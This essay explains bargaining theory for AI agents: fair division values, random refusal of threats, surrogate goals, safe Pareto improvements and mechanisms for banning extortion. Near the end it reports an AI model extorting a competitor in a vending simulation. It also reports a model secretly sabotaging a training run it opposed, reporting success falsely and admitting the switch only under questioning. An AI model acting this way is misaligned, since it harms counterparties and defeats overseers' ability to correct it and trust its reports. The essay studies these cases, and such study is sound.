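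Diffractor's first suggestion keeps the equal split but starts it from what the players would actually do if the talks failed. Each player's fallback must be its best response to the other's, so Alice can't choose to press a button that costs her $500. This is close to the response baseline in Rule 1, but it determines how the players share the gains rather than forbidding anything. But many games have several such fallbacks, and each player will argue for the one that suits it. A commenter adds that agents might change their own preferences beforehand to get a better fallback.

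### The ROSE value

Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. It has these properties, among others:

- The players get the largest possible total.
- Each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself.
- Adding an option that only duplicates existing ones changes nothing.
- A tiny change in payoffs has only a small effect on the result.
- Giving players buttons that destroy payoffs, cost nothing to press and work alongside any other action changes nothing.

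The simplest case has one player who acts and another who can only pay. Suppose the actor has three options:

| Option | Actor gets | Payer gets |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 8 |
| Z | 3 | −10 |

Y has the largest total payoff, 10. Without a payment, the actor would choose X and get 4. Under the ROSE value, the payer gives the actor 2 to choose Y, so the actor ends up with 4 and the payer with 6. The CoCo value starts from the actor's threat to choose Z and gives the actor 11.5, which leaves the payer with −1.5.

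An owner could exploit a rule that starts from X and splits the gain equally, even though it might seem fairer, by training an agent to enjoy doing harm just a little. The rule would give the actor 6.5 and the payer 3.5. But if the actor liked Z very slightly more, so that it was worth 4.01, Z would become the starting point and the actor's share would jump to about 12. The same change would raise the ROSE value only from 4 to 4.01.

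Diffractor proves that no other division of this simple case will do, using most of the properties above and the assumption that the actor never gains by losing an option. In the example, the proof goes like this:

1. Imagine that the actor can choose only Y or a new option, R, that gives the actor 4 and the payer 6. The actor can guarantee itself 4, the payer gets at least 6 whatever happens, and the total can't exceed 10. The result must be 4 and 6.
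2. Give the actor buttons that destroy payoffs. By assumption, this changes nothing.
3. Add X and Z. The actor could already produce the same payoffs by choosing R and destroying some of them, so this changes nothing either.
4. Take away R and the buttons, which leaves the original game. Losing options can't raise the actor's share above 4, and the actor can still get 4 from X, so the result is still 4 and 6.

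When both players can act, a coin toss decides who has the initiative. The player with the initiative commits to an action, expects the other to respond selfishly, and pays it just enough to choose the response with the largest total payoff instead. The most that player 1 can extract this way, e₁, is the largest total payoff available after its action minus the most that player 2 could then get for itself. If player 2 has a better plan for the two of them, it offers player 1 exactly e₁ to go along with it and keeps the rest.

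If M is the largest total in the whole game, player 1 gets e₁ when it has the initiative and M − e₂ when it doesn't. Its ROSE value is the average, ½M + ½(e₁ − e₂).

Alice's button now earns her nothing. If she does nothing, the total is $20,000 and Bob has $10,000, so she can extract $10,000, the amount she already has. If she presses the button, the total falls to $9,500 and Bob has nothing, so she can extract $9,500. This happens because the button lowers the total by at least as much as it lowers what Bob could get for himself. Diffractor proves that the same holds for buttons of any strength and for any number of players, with the value averaged over every order in which they could take the initiative.

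The sprinkler example shows the drawback of this result. While both sprinklers work, the ROSE value gives each neighbour 3. If one breaks, its owner gets 5 and the other neighbour gets 1, so a neighbour gains 2 by breaking their own sprinkler. The ROSE value reduces the reward for acquiring weapons but can reward an agent for giving up useful options, which could encourage commitment races.

### Prices and ransoms

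The buttons in Diffractor's theorem do the same damage whatever the other player does, but extorters usually make the damage depend on whether the target pays. Diffractor acknowledges that the ROSE value rewards threats of this kind. Suppose Alice can bind herself to press the button unless Bob hands over $1,000. If she has the initiative, Bob can keep at most $9,000, so she gets $11,000. If Bob has the initiative, he commits to paying nothing and she gets $10,000. Being able to make this threat therefore earns her $500 on average.

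The formulas compare as follows:

| What the threatener can do | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Alice can press the button | Bob loses $4,750 | Bob loses nothing |
| She can also bind herself to press it unless Bob pays $1,000 | Bob loses $4,750 | Bob loses $500 |
| She can demand $10,000 in the same way | Bob loses $4,750 | Bob loses $5,000 |
| Column can bind itself to play right if Row plays top | Row gets 2 | Row gets 1.5 |

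The ROSE value ties Alice's reward to the size of her demand instead of the damage she could do. This helps if she wants $10 and threatens to destroy $10,000, but not if she demands everything. The CoCo value does better in the two-by-two game because it includes what Column would lose if the threat were carried out. With the ROSE value, Row would get only 1.75 even if Column couldn't make conditional commitments, since Column could still commit to its lottery between left and right.

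It is hard to fix this without spoiling ordinary trade. One critic of the ROSE value imagines a baker who has already made a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The loaf is worth nothing to the baker, so the customer needs to pay only a cent. If they had negotiated before the baking, the customer would have paid $1.01 to cover the $1 cost of the ingredients. A customer with only an even chance of wanting bread could agree to pay $2.02 if she did. Agreeing beforehand keeps the baker from losing money on the ingredients, but still leaves almost no profit.

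The baker does better if the model lets him name a price that the customer can accept or refuse. If the loaf is worth $5 to her, the ROSE value then sets the price at $2.50. But by naming a price, the baker commits to throwing the loaf away unless she pays, just as Alice commits to pressing the button unless Bob pays. The formula can't reward the baker's commitment without also rewarding Alice's, because it depends only on what each player can extract. An absence baseline distinguishes the two cases, because a customer who refuses to pay is no worse off than if there were no baker, while Bob would be much better off if there were no Alice.

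### Refusing at random

A target can also make threats unprofitable without getting anyone to agree to a formula. One example is Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing unfair offers in the ultimatum game. If the responder considers an even split of $10 fair and the proposer demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects just under $5, the responder expects about $3.33, and about $1.67 goes to waste on average.

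In general, if the fair share is F and the proposer demands D, the responder accepts with a probability just under F/D. These are the approximate results for larger demands:

| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

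A responder that turned down every unfair offer would also deter unfair demands, but it would get nothing whenever deterrence failed.

The more a refusal hurts the aggressor, the less often the target has to refuse. In one game of chicken, a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves, each loses 100 in a crash, and the fair outcome is worth 2 to each. If the target swerves 97% of the time, an aggressor who goes straight averages 1.85, less than the 2 it could get by cooperating.

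The policy is less attractive for Bob. Alice has no fair claim on his money, so he has to reduce her expected gain to zero, and carrying out the threat after a refusal costs her only $500. If she demands x and carrying out the threat costs her c, he must refuse with a probability of at least x/(x + c). For a demand of $1,000, that is two thirds, and Bob loses $7,000 on average if Alice still makes the threat and carries it out whenever he refuses. As c approaches zero, the required probability approaches 1. If Bob has no idea what the threat would cost her, he has to refuse every time, because any chance of payment might make the threat worthwhile.

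A proposer who can try again can still profit from an unfair demand. Suppose it demands $9 of $10 and, if turned down, offers an even split. The responder accepts the first demand five times in nine and the second every time, so the proposer averages about $7.22. To prevent this, the responder can make its first refusal final. But sometimes a proposer comes back with a better offer because it has learned something new, and the responder would then lose a good deal. The responder can't easily tell such a proposer from one that was only testing it.

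### A threatener that ignores the policy

Random refusal works only if the proposer takes the responder's policy into account when it decides what to demand. The proposer could instead commit to demanding $6 whatever the policy is. Here are the approximate payoffs, with the proposer's first, if the only possible demands are $5 and $6:

| | Responder refuses $6 one time in six | Responder always accepts |
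|---|---|---|
| Proposer adapts its demand to the policy | 5, 5 | 6, 4 |
| Proposer always demands $6 | 5, 3.33 | 6, 4 |

If the responder's policy is fixed, the proposer can't gain by insisting on $6. But if the proposer's demand is fixed, the responder does better by accepting it, because $4 is more than $3.33. The top left and bottom right outcomes are both equilibria. As with threats in general, the payoffs don't determine which side should adapt to the other.

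Insisting on $6 also costs the proposer very little. It gets just under $5 on average against a firm responder, instead of exactly $5, and $6 against one that gives way. It may as well insist if it thinks there is any real chance that the responder will give way. The responder can discourage this by refusing more often. If it refused half of all demands for $6, an insistent proposer would expect only $3, but the responder would expect only $2.

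Defenders of the policy reply that the target should treat a threatener that ignores the target's policy like any other. Someone built or modified the threatener to be stubborn because they expected targets to give in, so giving in would encourage more such threats. This works if the target knows where the threat came from. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that came loose by itself, because swerving doesn't make more boulders fall. An extorter therefore has a reason to make its threat look like something nobody chose, or to send an agent with no authority to negotiate, as companies do with some customer service staff. The target has to work out whether somebody chose the behaviour to influence it, and Elhauge's test depends on the same question about history.

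Targets could gain an advantage from outside the game if many of them adopted the same policy and made it widely known, because a threatener would then expect refusals everywhere. But threateners could also build a common reputation for never backing down. Two AI systems that both follow the refusal policy will avoid most of the damage. However, separately developed systems may not reason alike, especially when each could gain by reasoning differently.

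### Different ideas of fairness

The responder can't tell an honest disagreement about fairness from an unfair demand. If the proposer believes it deserves $6, perhaps because it did more of the work, the responder still refuses one time in six. Most deals go through when the disagreement is small, but a third fail if the proposer thinks its fair share is $7.50.

These failures mostly hurt the responder. When the proposer thinks it deserves $7.50, the responder's average falls from $5 to about $1.67. The proposer still averages almost $5, which is what it would have got by asking for an even split, so it has little reason to reconsider its standard. The responder could revise its own standard after a run of failed deals, but others could then teach it to accept less by making greedy demands and putting up with the refusals. In a negotiation over many issues, two reasonable standards could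 differ so much that the policy wastes nearly as much as flat refusal.

### What a mechanism could adopt

A commitment mechanism could use the CoCo value to settle disputes if it first removed aggressive threats, calculating the competitive part using only actions that the combined rule allows. Alice's button would then be excluded, and Bob would keep his $10,000. The vendors' division would stay the same, because each would have gone to the beach anyway. Kalai and Kalai show that a computer can find the value quickly when both players know all the payoffs. The mechanism would still need to know those payoffs, and an agent that wanted a larger share could misreport them.

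The ROSE value would be a reasonable default where the mechanism can list the players' actions but can't tell which ones are weapons. It would remove the reward for owning a destructive tool, although agents would need some other reason not to throw away useful options. The mechanism would still need a separate non-aggression rule for conditional commitments, with a baseline to decide which are offers to trade and which are extortion.

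A commitment mechanism would make random refusal work better. It could let agents publish refusal rates that they can't change during a negotiation. It could draw the random numbers, so that neither side could rig them, and allow only one draw per dispute unless someone proved that the facts had changed. It could also publish a standard division for common kinds of deal, which would lead to fewer honest disagreements.

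The mechanism could even settle which agent has to adapt to the other. If every agent accepted a default refusal policy on joining, no agent inside the mechanism could commit to a demand before its target had a policy. A proposer that still insisted on $6 would know in advance that this would slightly lower its expected payoff, and the mechanism could raise the refusal rate for agents that kept insisting.

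Agents outside the mechanism don't have to follow its division rules or respect its order of commitments. A target can still use random refusal against them, because random refusal doesn't require their consent. But if an outsider with a button like Alice's isn't deterred, Bob's policy will get his money destroyed two times out of three.

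## Surrogate goals: making a carried-out threat harmless

Refusing Alice would be much less dangerous for Bob if carrying out her threat destroyed nothing he valued. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent, hoping that threats will target that goal instead of the things the person cares about. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

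### Burning money instead of buying adverts

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives an example in which Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the adverts, so she can threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, she is $100 poorer and Bob's business is unharmed.

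Bob's agent has to react equally to both threats. If it gave in more often to the threat of adverts, Alice would make that threat instead. If it gave in more often to the threat of burning money, threatening Bob would become more profitable. But once Alice has threatened to burn her money, Bob would like his agent to refuse, because the burning doesn't hurt him. A surrogate goal is therefore a commitment to treat a harmless threat like a harmful one, and it works only if Alice believes that the agent will keep it.

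The same trick works on Alice's button, which costs her $500 to press and destroys Bob's $10,000. Suppose Bob's agent treats Alice burning $500 exactly as it treats her pressing the button, and she demands $1,000 as before:

| How often Bob refuses | Alice's expected gain, either way | Bob's expected loss (button) | Bob's expected loss (burning) | Joint loss (button) | Joint loss (burning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
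| Never | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $850 | $1,900 | $900 | $1,050 | $50 |
| One third | $500 | $4,000 | $667 | $3,500 | $167 |
| 60% | $100 | $6,400 | $400 | $6,300 | $300 |

The surrogate goal removes most of the waste but leaves Alice's gain untouched. If Bob always pays, it does nothing for him.

Since Alice does equally well either way, she might still choose the button, and a player who breaks ties by hurting others certainly would. Bob's agent could give in slightly less often to threats to press the button, but this would change how it treats a threatener who has never heard of the surrogate goal. It could instead treat burning $499 as equal to pressing the button, which would save Alice a dollar.

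### Choosing a goal and making it believable

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes an agent that fears death threats and starts to care about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so this goal rarely interferes with the agent's other goals. A goal of preventing money from being burned would interfere more, because the agent might waste resources on preventing fires. Baumann suggests making the goal dormant, so that the agent acts on it only in response to threats. The agent then has to distinguish threats from offers to trade, which is difficult.

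A threatener who wants to maximize pressure might also threaten the original goal and the surrogate together. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, so that the threatener can increase the pressure by making a bigger sphere.

Once the agent has its new goal, it also has a reason to hide it, since revealing it invites threats. Announcing the change beforehand is easier, and developers could also build the goal in from the start. But observers often infer what an agent wants from what it does. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that an agent that often takes steps to stay alive clearly cares about survival, while one that never uses resources to prevent spheres gives no sign of caring about them. To prove that the surrogate goal is real, the agent could devote some resources to it, or its developers could let others inspect its goals.

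The surrogate goal must also last. An agent that truly wants to avoid the sphere has a reason to protect itself by adopting another surrogate goal or deleting the first one, so it needs a further commitment to do neither.

Surrogate goals have an additional problem in groups such as families. A death threat against one person puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of those goals puts pressure on only one relative, so the threatener may prefer the death threat. The relatives could share a surrogate goal, but each might prefer an unusual one that attracts fewer threats.

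### Improvements that are safe whatever happens

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalizes the idea. Players send representatives to play a game for them, trusting the representatives' skill but unable to predict what they will do. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves every player at least as well off as the original instructions would have, however the representatives would have played, and sometimes makes someone better off. The players don't have to agree on what would have happened under the original instructions or on what would be fair.

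For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could tell their representatives to accept a lottery with the same odds as the war. Each country is as likely to get the territory as it would be if they fought, and neither suffers the losses of a war. Surrogate goals are another example, as are some of the disarmament agreements that Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld have since found a way to improve many more games by bringing in an outsider. In a game of chicken, for example, suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The total is 6 unless they crash, when it is −18. The drivers write down their moves in a token game. Whatever they write, they carry out an outcome with a total of 6 and make payments that leave each of them with what the written moves would have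 given. If both wrote "straight", each ends up with −9, and the 24 that a crash would have destroyed goes to whoever holds a certificate that the drivers sold beforehand.

If a buyer thinks each driver will write "straight" one time in six, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the certificate is worth 24/36, or two thirds. The drivers split this sum, so each gains a third whatever happens. They must not learn the price before they play, because it might change their expectations. They also must not make other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by making a crash more likely.

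### Programs that renegotiate

A safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone better off if everyone adopts it, but each player might still do better by declining. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) asked when self-interested players would choose such improvements on their own. In their model, players submit programs that can read one another's code.

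In their example, two programs try to schedule a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second owner. The second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the programs insist on different slots, no meeting happens and both owners get 0.

Each owner can wrap their original program in a renegotiation program, which works like this:

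1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, run the original program.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both original programs ran.
3. If they would fail to agree, compare the fallback outcomes that the two programs would accept. Each fallback must leave both owners at least as well off as the failure would.
4. If the lists overlap, carry out an outcome from the overlap that leaves no room for a further improvement within it. Otherwise, let the failure stand.

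A program can make its list depend on the other program's list. Otherwise, a player who adds a modest fallback to help against a stubborn opponent could miss out on a better deal with a flexible one.

Under certain assumptions, each player is willing to accept enough fallbacks to guarantee everyone at least the payoff from their least favourite Pareto-efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, this guarantees each owner a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The first owner can safely offer a fallback worth 1 to the second, because the second could get that much anyway by giving in. But if the first owner offered a coin toss between the first two slots, worth 2 to each, the second could insist on its favourite slot, knowing that it would get 2 if the talks failed. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the guarantee can't be higher in general.

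The guarantee matters more when failure to agree does great harm. Macé and colleagues' explanation of the result, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, describes two nations dividing a territory worth 100. Each would lose 50 on average in a war. The guarantee raises the worst outcome from −50 to 0, the payoff from conceding the whole territory.

How much this would help Bob depends on what Alice can demand. If the only efficient outcomes are that he keeps his money or pays her $1,000, the guarantee leaves him with at least $9,000, even if the talks fail. If she can demand all $10,000, his least favourite efficient outcome leaves him with nothing, so the guarantee doesn't help him.

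The result assumes that the players choose their programs independently, know everyone's payoffs and can read one another's code exactly. They must also prefer to renegotiate when doing so doesn't change their expected payoff. Most importantly, each must believe that its willingness to accept a fallback won't make the others bargain harder against it.

This last assumption is in doubt. Lukas Finnveden objected to the argument for it, and one of the researchers concedes that the argument is "pretty questionable" as originally stated, in *Update for readers*, a note at the top of the explanation by Macé and colleagues. If Alice's program offers the fallback unconditionally, Bob's program may be able to narrow its own list to get a better deal without losing the fallback. A possible fix is to offer the fallback only to programs that don't do this, but the researcher was not very confident that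 it would work.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In the April 2026 paper that the advert example comes from, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, or it will pay to spread damaging rumours about his business. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

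The models could either give in or refuse, and the experimenters sampled 20 answers per scenario. They first had to adjust the ordinary prompts because some models seemed never to give in, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
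- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- **Three-step scaffold.** The model checks for a surrogate threat, translates it into the equivalent ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation. Each step happens in a separate conversation.
- **Scaffold with fine-tuned translation.** This is the same procedure, with a model specially trained for the second step.

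The separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless. In the scaffold's last step, the model receives only an ordinary threat.

The experimenters tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. They measured the average squared difference between how often a model gave in to surrogate threats under each method and how often it had originally given in to ordinary ones. On this scale, an error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning had the smallest error, the three-step scaffold had a slightly larger one, and prompting had a much larger one. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so its scaffold produced valid answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

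A further 1,216 scenarios tested whether the models became too eager to stop money from burning when nobody was making a threat. These are the approximate changes in how often they acted to prevent it:

| Method | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Three-step scaffold | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | More than 10% |

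The scaffold and fine-tuning had little or no effect on general ability tests. Prompting greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because it refused to answer more often, but did not affect GPT-4's. The experimenters favour the scaffold because its side effects were milder.

These results show that a model can treat two matched threats alike when it can only give in or refuse. A real target might respond to attack adverts with adverts of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The scenarios also supplied the threats, so the experiment did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and threaten that instead.

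### How agents could lock themselves out

Developers could accidentally rule out such improvements. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, distinguishes two ways this could happen. Agents might lose the ability to make an improvement, or they might act in ways that leave others with no reason to agree to one.

For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system would lose the ability to adopt a surrogate goal, even to prevent further destruction. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans.

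If a simulated war will replace a real one, both sides have less to fear from failed negotiations and may demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. Each side will therefore want to know that the other won't raise its demands because of the agreement. One possible condition is for an agent to demand the same whether or not its counterpart takes part in the agreement. DiGiovanni notes that an agent could meet this condition by demanding 60% from everyone, even if it would have demanded only 50% had it known beforehand that its counterpart would stay out. The higher demand could cause a real conflict with a counterpart that stayed out. A stricter condition would require the agent to demand only 50%, but researchers have not settled whether that condition is necessary.

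The order of decisions may also matter. If Bob first arranges for threats to be harmless and then decides how firmly his agent should resist them, he has every reason to tell it never to give in, and Alice would gain nothing by threatening the surrogate. If the agent instead adopts the surrogate goal first and then itself decides how firmly to resist, it will take the threats seriously. An early promise never to give in could therefore make a surrogate goal useless later.

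The Center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to look for simple risk factors that developers could check. In its informal experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

### Would there be more threats?

A surrogate goal that matches the original threat exactly doesn't make threats more profitable, but an exact match may be hard to find, and an inexact one can create a threat that would not otherwise exist. Suppose pressing the button costs Alice $500 and also exposes her to an expected fine of $2,000. If Bob refuses 40% of the time, she expects to lose $400 by threatening to press it, so she leaves him alone. But if his agent takes a threat to burn $500 just as seriously, she can expect to gain $400 by making that threat instead.

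Bob could prevent this by having his agent take the threat seriously only if Alice would burn $2,500. But if she can avoid the fine, she will go back to the button, because it costs her only $500. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this uncertainty about what a threat would cost the threatener. In this example, the lower figure costs Bob $600 on average whether or not Alice can avoid the fine. The higher figure costs him $4,600 if she can avoid it and nothing if she can't. He should choose the lower figure if he thinks there is more than about a 13% chance that she can avoid the fine.

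Threats may also become more common because targets take fewer precautions. At a 10% refusal rate, Bob was willing to pay $1,500 for complete protection from Alice's button. With a surrogate goal, a threat costs him only $900 on average, so he would rather go unprotected. Alice then threatens him, but their joint loss is $50 instead of the $1,500 he would have spent on protection. Bob had also turned down a $300 deal because it gave Alice a one in five chance to threaten him. That risk now costs him $180 instead of $380, so he can accept the deal.

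A ban that worked would save Bob both the $1,000 and the $10,000, but the mechanism would have to define aggression, determine what each party was entitled to and make exceptions for self-defence. A surrogate goal requires none of this, since nobody has to decide whether a threat is justified. It does require a harmless act that is as bad for the threatener as the harmful one, and a dormant goal also requires a way to recognize threats. Surrogate goals also preserve deterrence, because a victim can threaten an attacker's surrogate goal as effectively as the original.

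Bob could use a surrogate goal and a ban together. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal before any measure that makes threats less profitable. Threateners might punish a target for taking such a measure, and the surrogate goal could then deflect the punishment.

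## Enforcing the rule among AI agents

Bob can adopt a surrogate goal by himself, but someone has to enforce a ban on extortion. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) describes many of the parts that a mechanism with such a ban would use. The paper defines agent infrastructure as shared systems outside the agents that shape how agents deal with others, much as traffic lights and speed cameras shape driving. Its examples include commitment devices, links between agents and legal persons, incident reports and tools for undoing an agent's actions.

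They don't propose a non-aggression rule. The procedure below joins their parts to the combined rule. That rule blocks a commitment that would leave the target worse off than if the committer were either uncommitted or absent, unless the commitment responds to a breach.

### From submission to penalty

| Step | Information needed | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent submits a commitment | The full program, who is behind the agent, and what the program can control | The agent, an identity service, the services that hold the assets |
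| The mechanism estimates the effect on others | What each target could do, and what it would get with the committer uncommitted or absent | Ownership and contract records, market prices, the target, an outside judge |
| The mechanism accepts or refuses | How reliable the estimate is, and what each kind of mistake would cost | The operator, under published standards |
| Somebody detects a breach | What each agent did, and whether it was answering an earlier breach | Transaction records, other agents, human users |
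| The mechanism answers the breach | The breaker's gain, the victim's loss and the chance of detection | The same records, an outside judge |

The mechanism needs to identify the user behind an agent at submission. Otherwise one user could open a hundred accounts, lose one account's deposit after each breach and continue with the rest. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", in which a service checks somebody's identity and links it to the agent, without necessarily making it public. Sun and colleagues doubt that identity checks can stop collusion, because software can create false identities more easily than people can. Requiring a large deposit for every account would make false identities expensive, but it would also keep out small honest traders.

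Estimating a commitment's effect on others is much harder. A smart contract can read a ledger, but as Chan and colleagues point out, it can't enforce an agreement about a building's condition without a reliable digital source of information about it. A mechanism could therefore start with commitments that only move the committer's own deposit. A promise to pay Bob from Alice's deposit can't leave him worse off than if she weren't there, so nobody has to work out his payoffs. A program that can access Bob's data would need the full check.

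The full check will make mistakes. Suppose 1% of submissions are extortion, and the mechanism catches 95% of these but wrongly refuses 5% of honest commitments. Out of 10,000 submissions, it would stop 95 threats and 495 honest commitments, so about five in six refusals would be wrong. Human reviewers could approve many of the honest commitments on appeal. They would have to decide before a commitment takes effect, because nobody could rely on a promise that a reviewer might cancel later.

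The company that built an agent may not see it break the rule. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest letting agents report one another, which would also cover agents that run on private computers, where no intermediary can watch them. They warn that attackers could flood such a system with false reports. If penalties were automatic, Alice could also extort Bob by threatening to report him falsely unless he pays her $1,000.

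The mechanism could reverse payments after a proven breach. Chan and colleagues imagine a sale that the parties agree to undo if an independent monitor finds that one agent tricked the other into dropping its safeguards. A similar clause could return Bob's $1,000 if he later proved extortion, so Alice would gain nothing even if he had given in. But merchants dislike sales that may be reversed, users may supervise their agents less if they can undo mistakes, and physical injuries can't be undone.

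The mechanism could also take the breaker's deposit, which would have to be large enough to account for undetected breaches. Sun and colleagues observe that penalties work badly when an agent can occasionally make an enormous gain, and cite an exploit that caused a $20 million loss. The alternative is a cryptographic proof that a program ran as promised. In 2023, such proofs worked for neural networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made them 10 to 20 times slower.

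Taking money is safer than automatic retaliation because a court or an operator can give money back. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The system's operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted it.

### Commitments made before bargaining begins

The procedure assumes that agents submit finished commitments. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes why they may not. In the model, two agents dispute a resource, and their interaction has two phases, before and after a time T when each first knows which single program the other has committed to.

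After T, the agents bargain. Each reports what it demands and what it will do if they fail to agree, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If their demands are compatible, they split the resource. If not, each follows its fallback plan.

Before T, an agent can do three kinds of thing:

- It can bind itself to some limits on its eventual program, such as never accepting less than half, without yet choosing the program.
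- It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other agent's commitments.
- It can prepare, for example by thinking or by developing better ways to commit.

DiGiovanni gives an example of a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two sides disagree. A non-aggression rule could ignore the demand and check the plan to fight. That plan would break the combined rule if an uncommitted agent would have backed down.

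Partial commitments are harder to check because the harm may come only from their combination. An agent might first bind itself to hand all later decisions to a successor, then months later train one that would rather attack than accept less than 70%. The mechanism would have found nothing wrong with the first commitment, so it would have to recheck the whole set whenever an agent added to it, and include the successor's design in that set. DiGiovanni also counts a resolution to follow a particular decision theory as a commitment, and it would be very difficult to predict whom such a resolution might harm.

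An agent may close its communication channels to protect itself. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet make it binding. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expects news of his commitment to influence her. If she shows that she won't receive that news, he has less reason to commit. But Bob can also close his channels, and the two may then commit to incompatible demands.

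Closed channels also weaken defensive commitments. In the earlier game of A, B and C, C protected B with a promise that made A's threat unprofitable, but the promise can't deter A if A never learns of it. A mechanism could reduce the benefit of not listening by keeping all submissions sealed and opening them together at a fixed time. Agents would then have no early news of other submissions to avoid, and none could gain by submitting first, though they could still announce binding demands outside the mechanism.

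DiGiovanni doesn't assume that agents predict each other's commitments accurately or reach an equilibrium. This is a reason to rely more on refusing bad commitments than on punishing them, since a penalty deters only an agent that expects it, while a refusal works whatever the agent believes. The model leaves out private information, reputation and the choices of human developers, and it treats every commitment as fully credible. It therefore offers little insight into agents that lie to the mechanism.

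### Ways around the rule

Alice could bind herself outside the mechanism, or before it exists. For example, she could wire her button to go off unless Bob pays, then join the mechanism and offer to disconnect the button for $1,000. If the baseline is what would happen without this new commitment, Bob loses everything in the baseline, so her threat looks like a generous offer. To prevent this, the mechanism would have to calculate baselines as if members' old commitments had never existed, which would require members to declare them.

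Members may hide old commitments, and outsiders don't have to declare anything. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn agents not to deal with others that lack certain safeguards, as browsers warn people about insecure websites. That would put pressure on extorters that need trading partners.

#### Making a victim dependent

A more patient extorter could first make its target depend on it. This has already happened in a simulated market where AI models ran competing vending machines and had been told that the less profitable ones would be shut down. According to a summary titled *Andon Labs*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies, then threatened to cut them off to dictate the competitor's prices. Andon Labs, which runs the simulation, reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that a later model,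 Claude Fable 5, planned to do the same.

As with Elhauge's supplier, the combined rule blocks this threat only if the supposed absence begins early enough, in this case before the customer became dependent. A contract would give the mechanism a start date, but there may be no such date if the customer became dependent gradually, one order at a time.

#### Using other agents to do the harm

Alice could also put $500 in escrow as a reward for anyone who destroys Bob's data, to be withdrawn only if Bob sends her $1,000. This program moves only her own money, so it would pass a check that covered only her deposit. The mechanism would have to account for what her payment would lead others to do. It could refuse every reward for damaging someone's property, but an honest insurance policy could also pay out on a vaguer condition, such as Bob's service going offline.

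The mechanism may also have to verify how an agent trained its successors. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) staged a scenario in which an AI research agent had objected to a planned training run. In one case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro put a file of zeros where the training program looked for its data, so the run didn't make the intended change. The logs looked normal, and Gemini reported success. It admitted the switch only when a project leader asked pointed questions.

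Gemini secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 did something similar once, while the other ten models never did. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, since the experimenters searched for scenarios that would produce failures. But a mechanism that relied on training logs could certify a successor as peaceful when nobody had trained it to be.

#### Lying about the baseline

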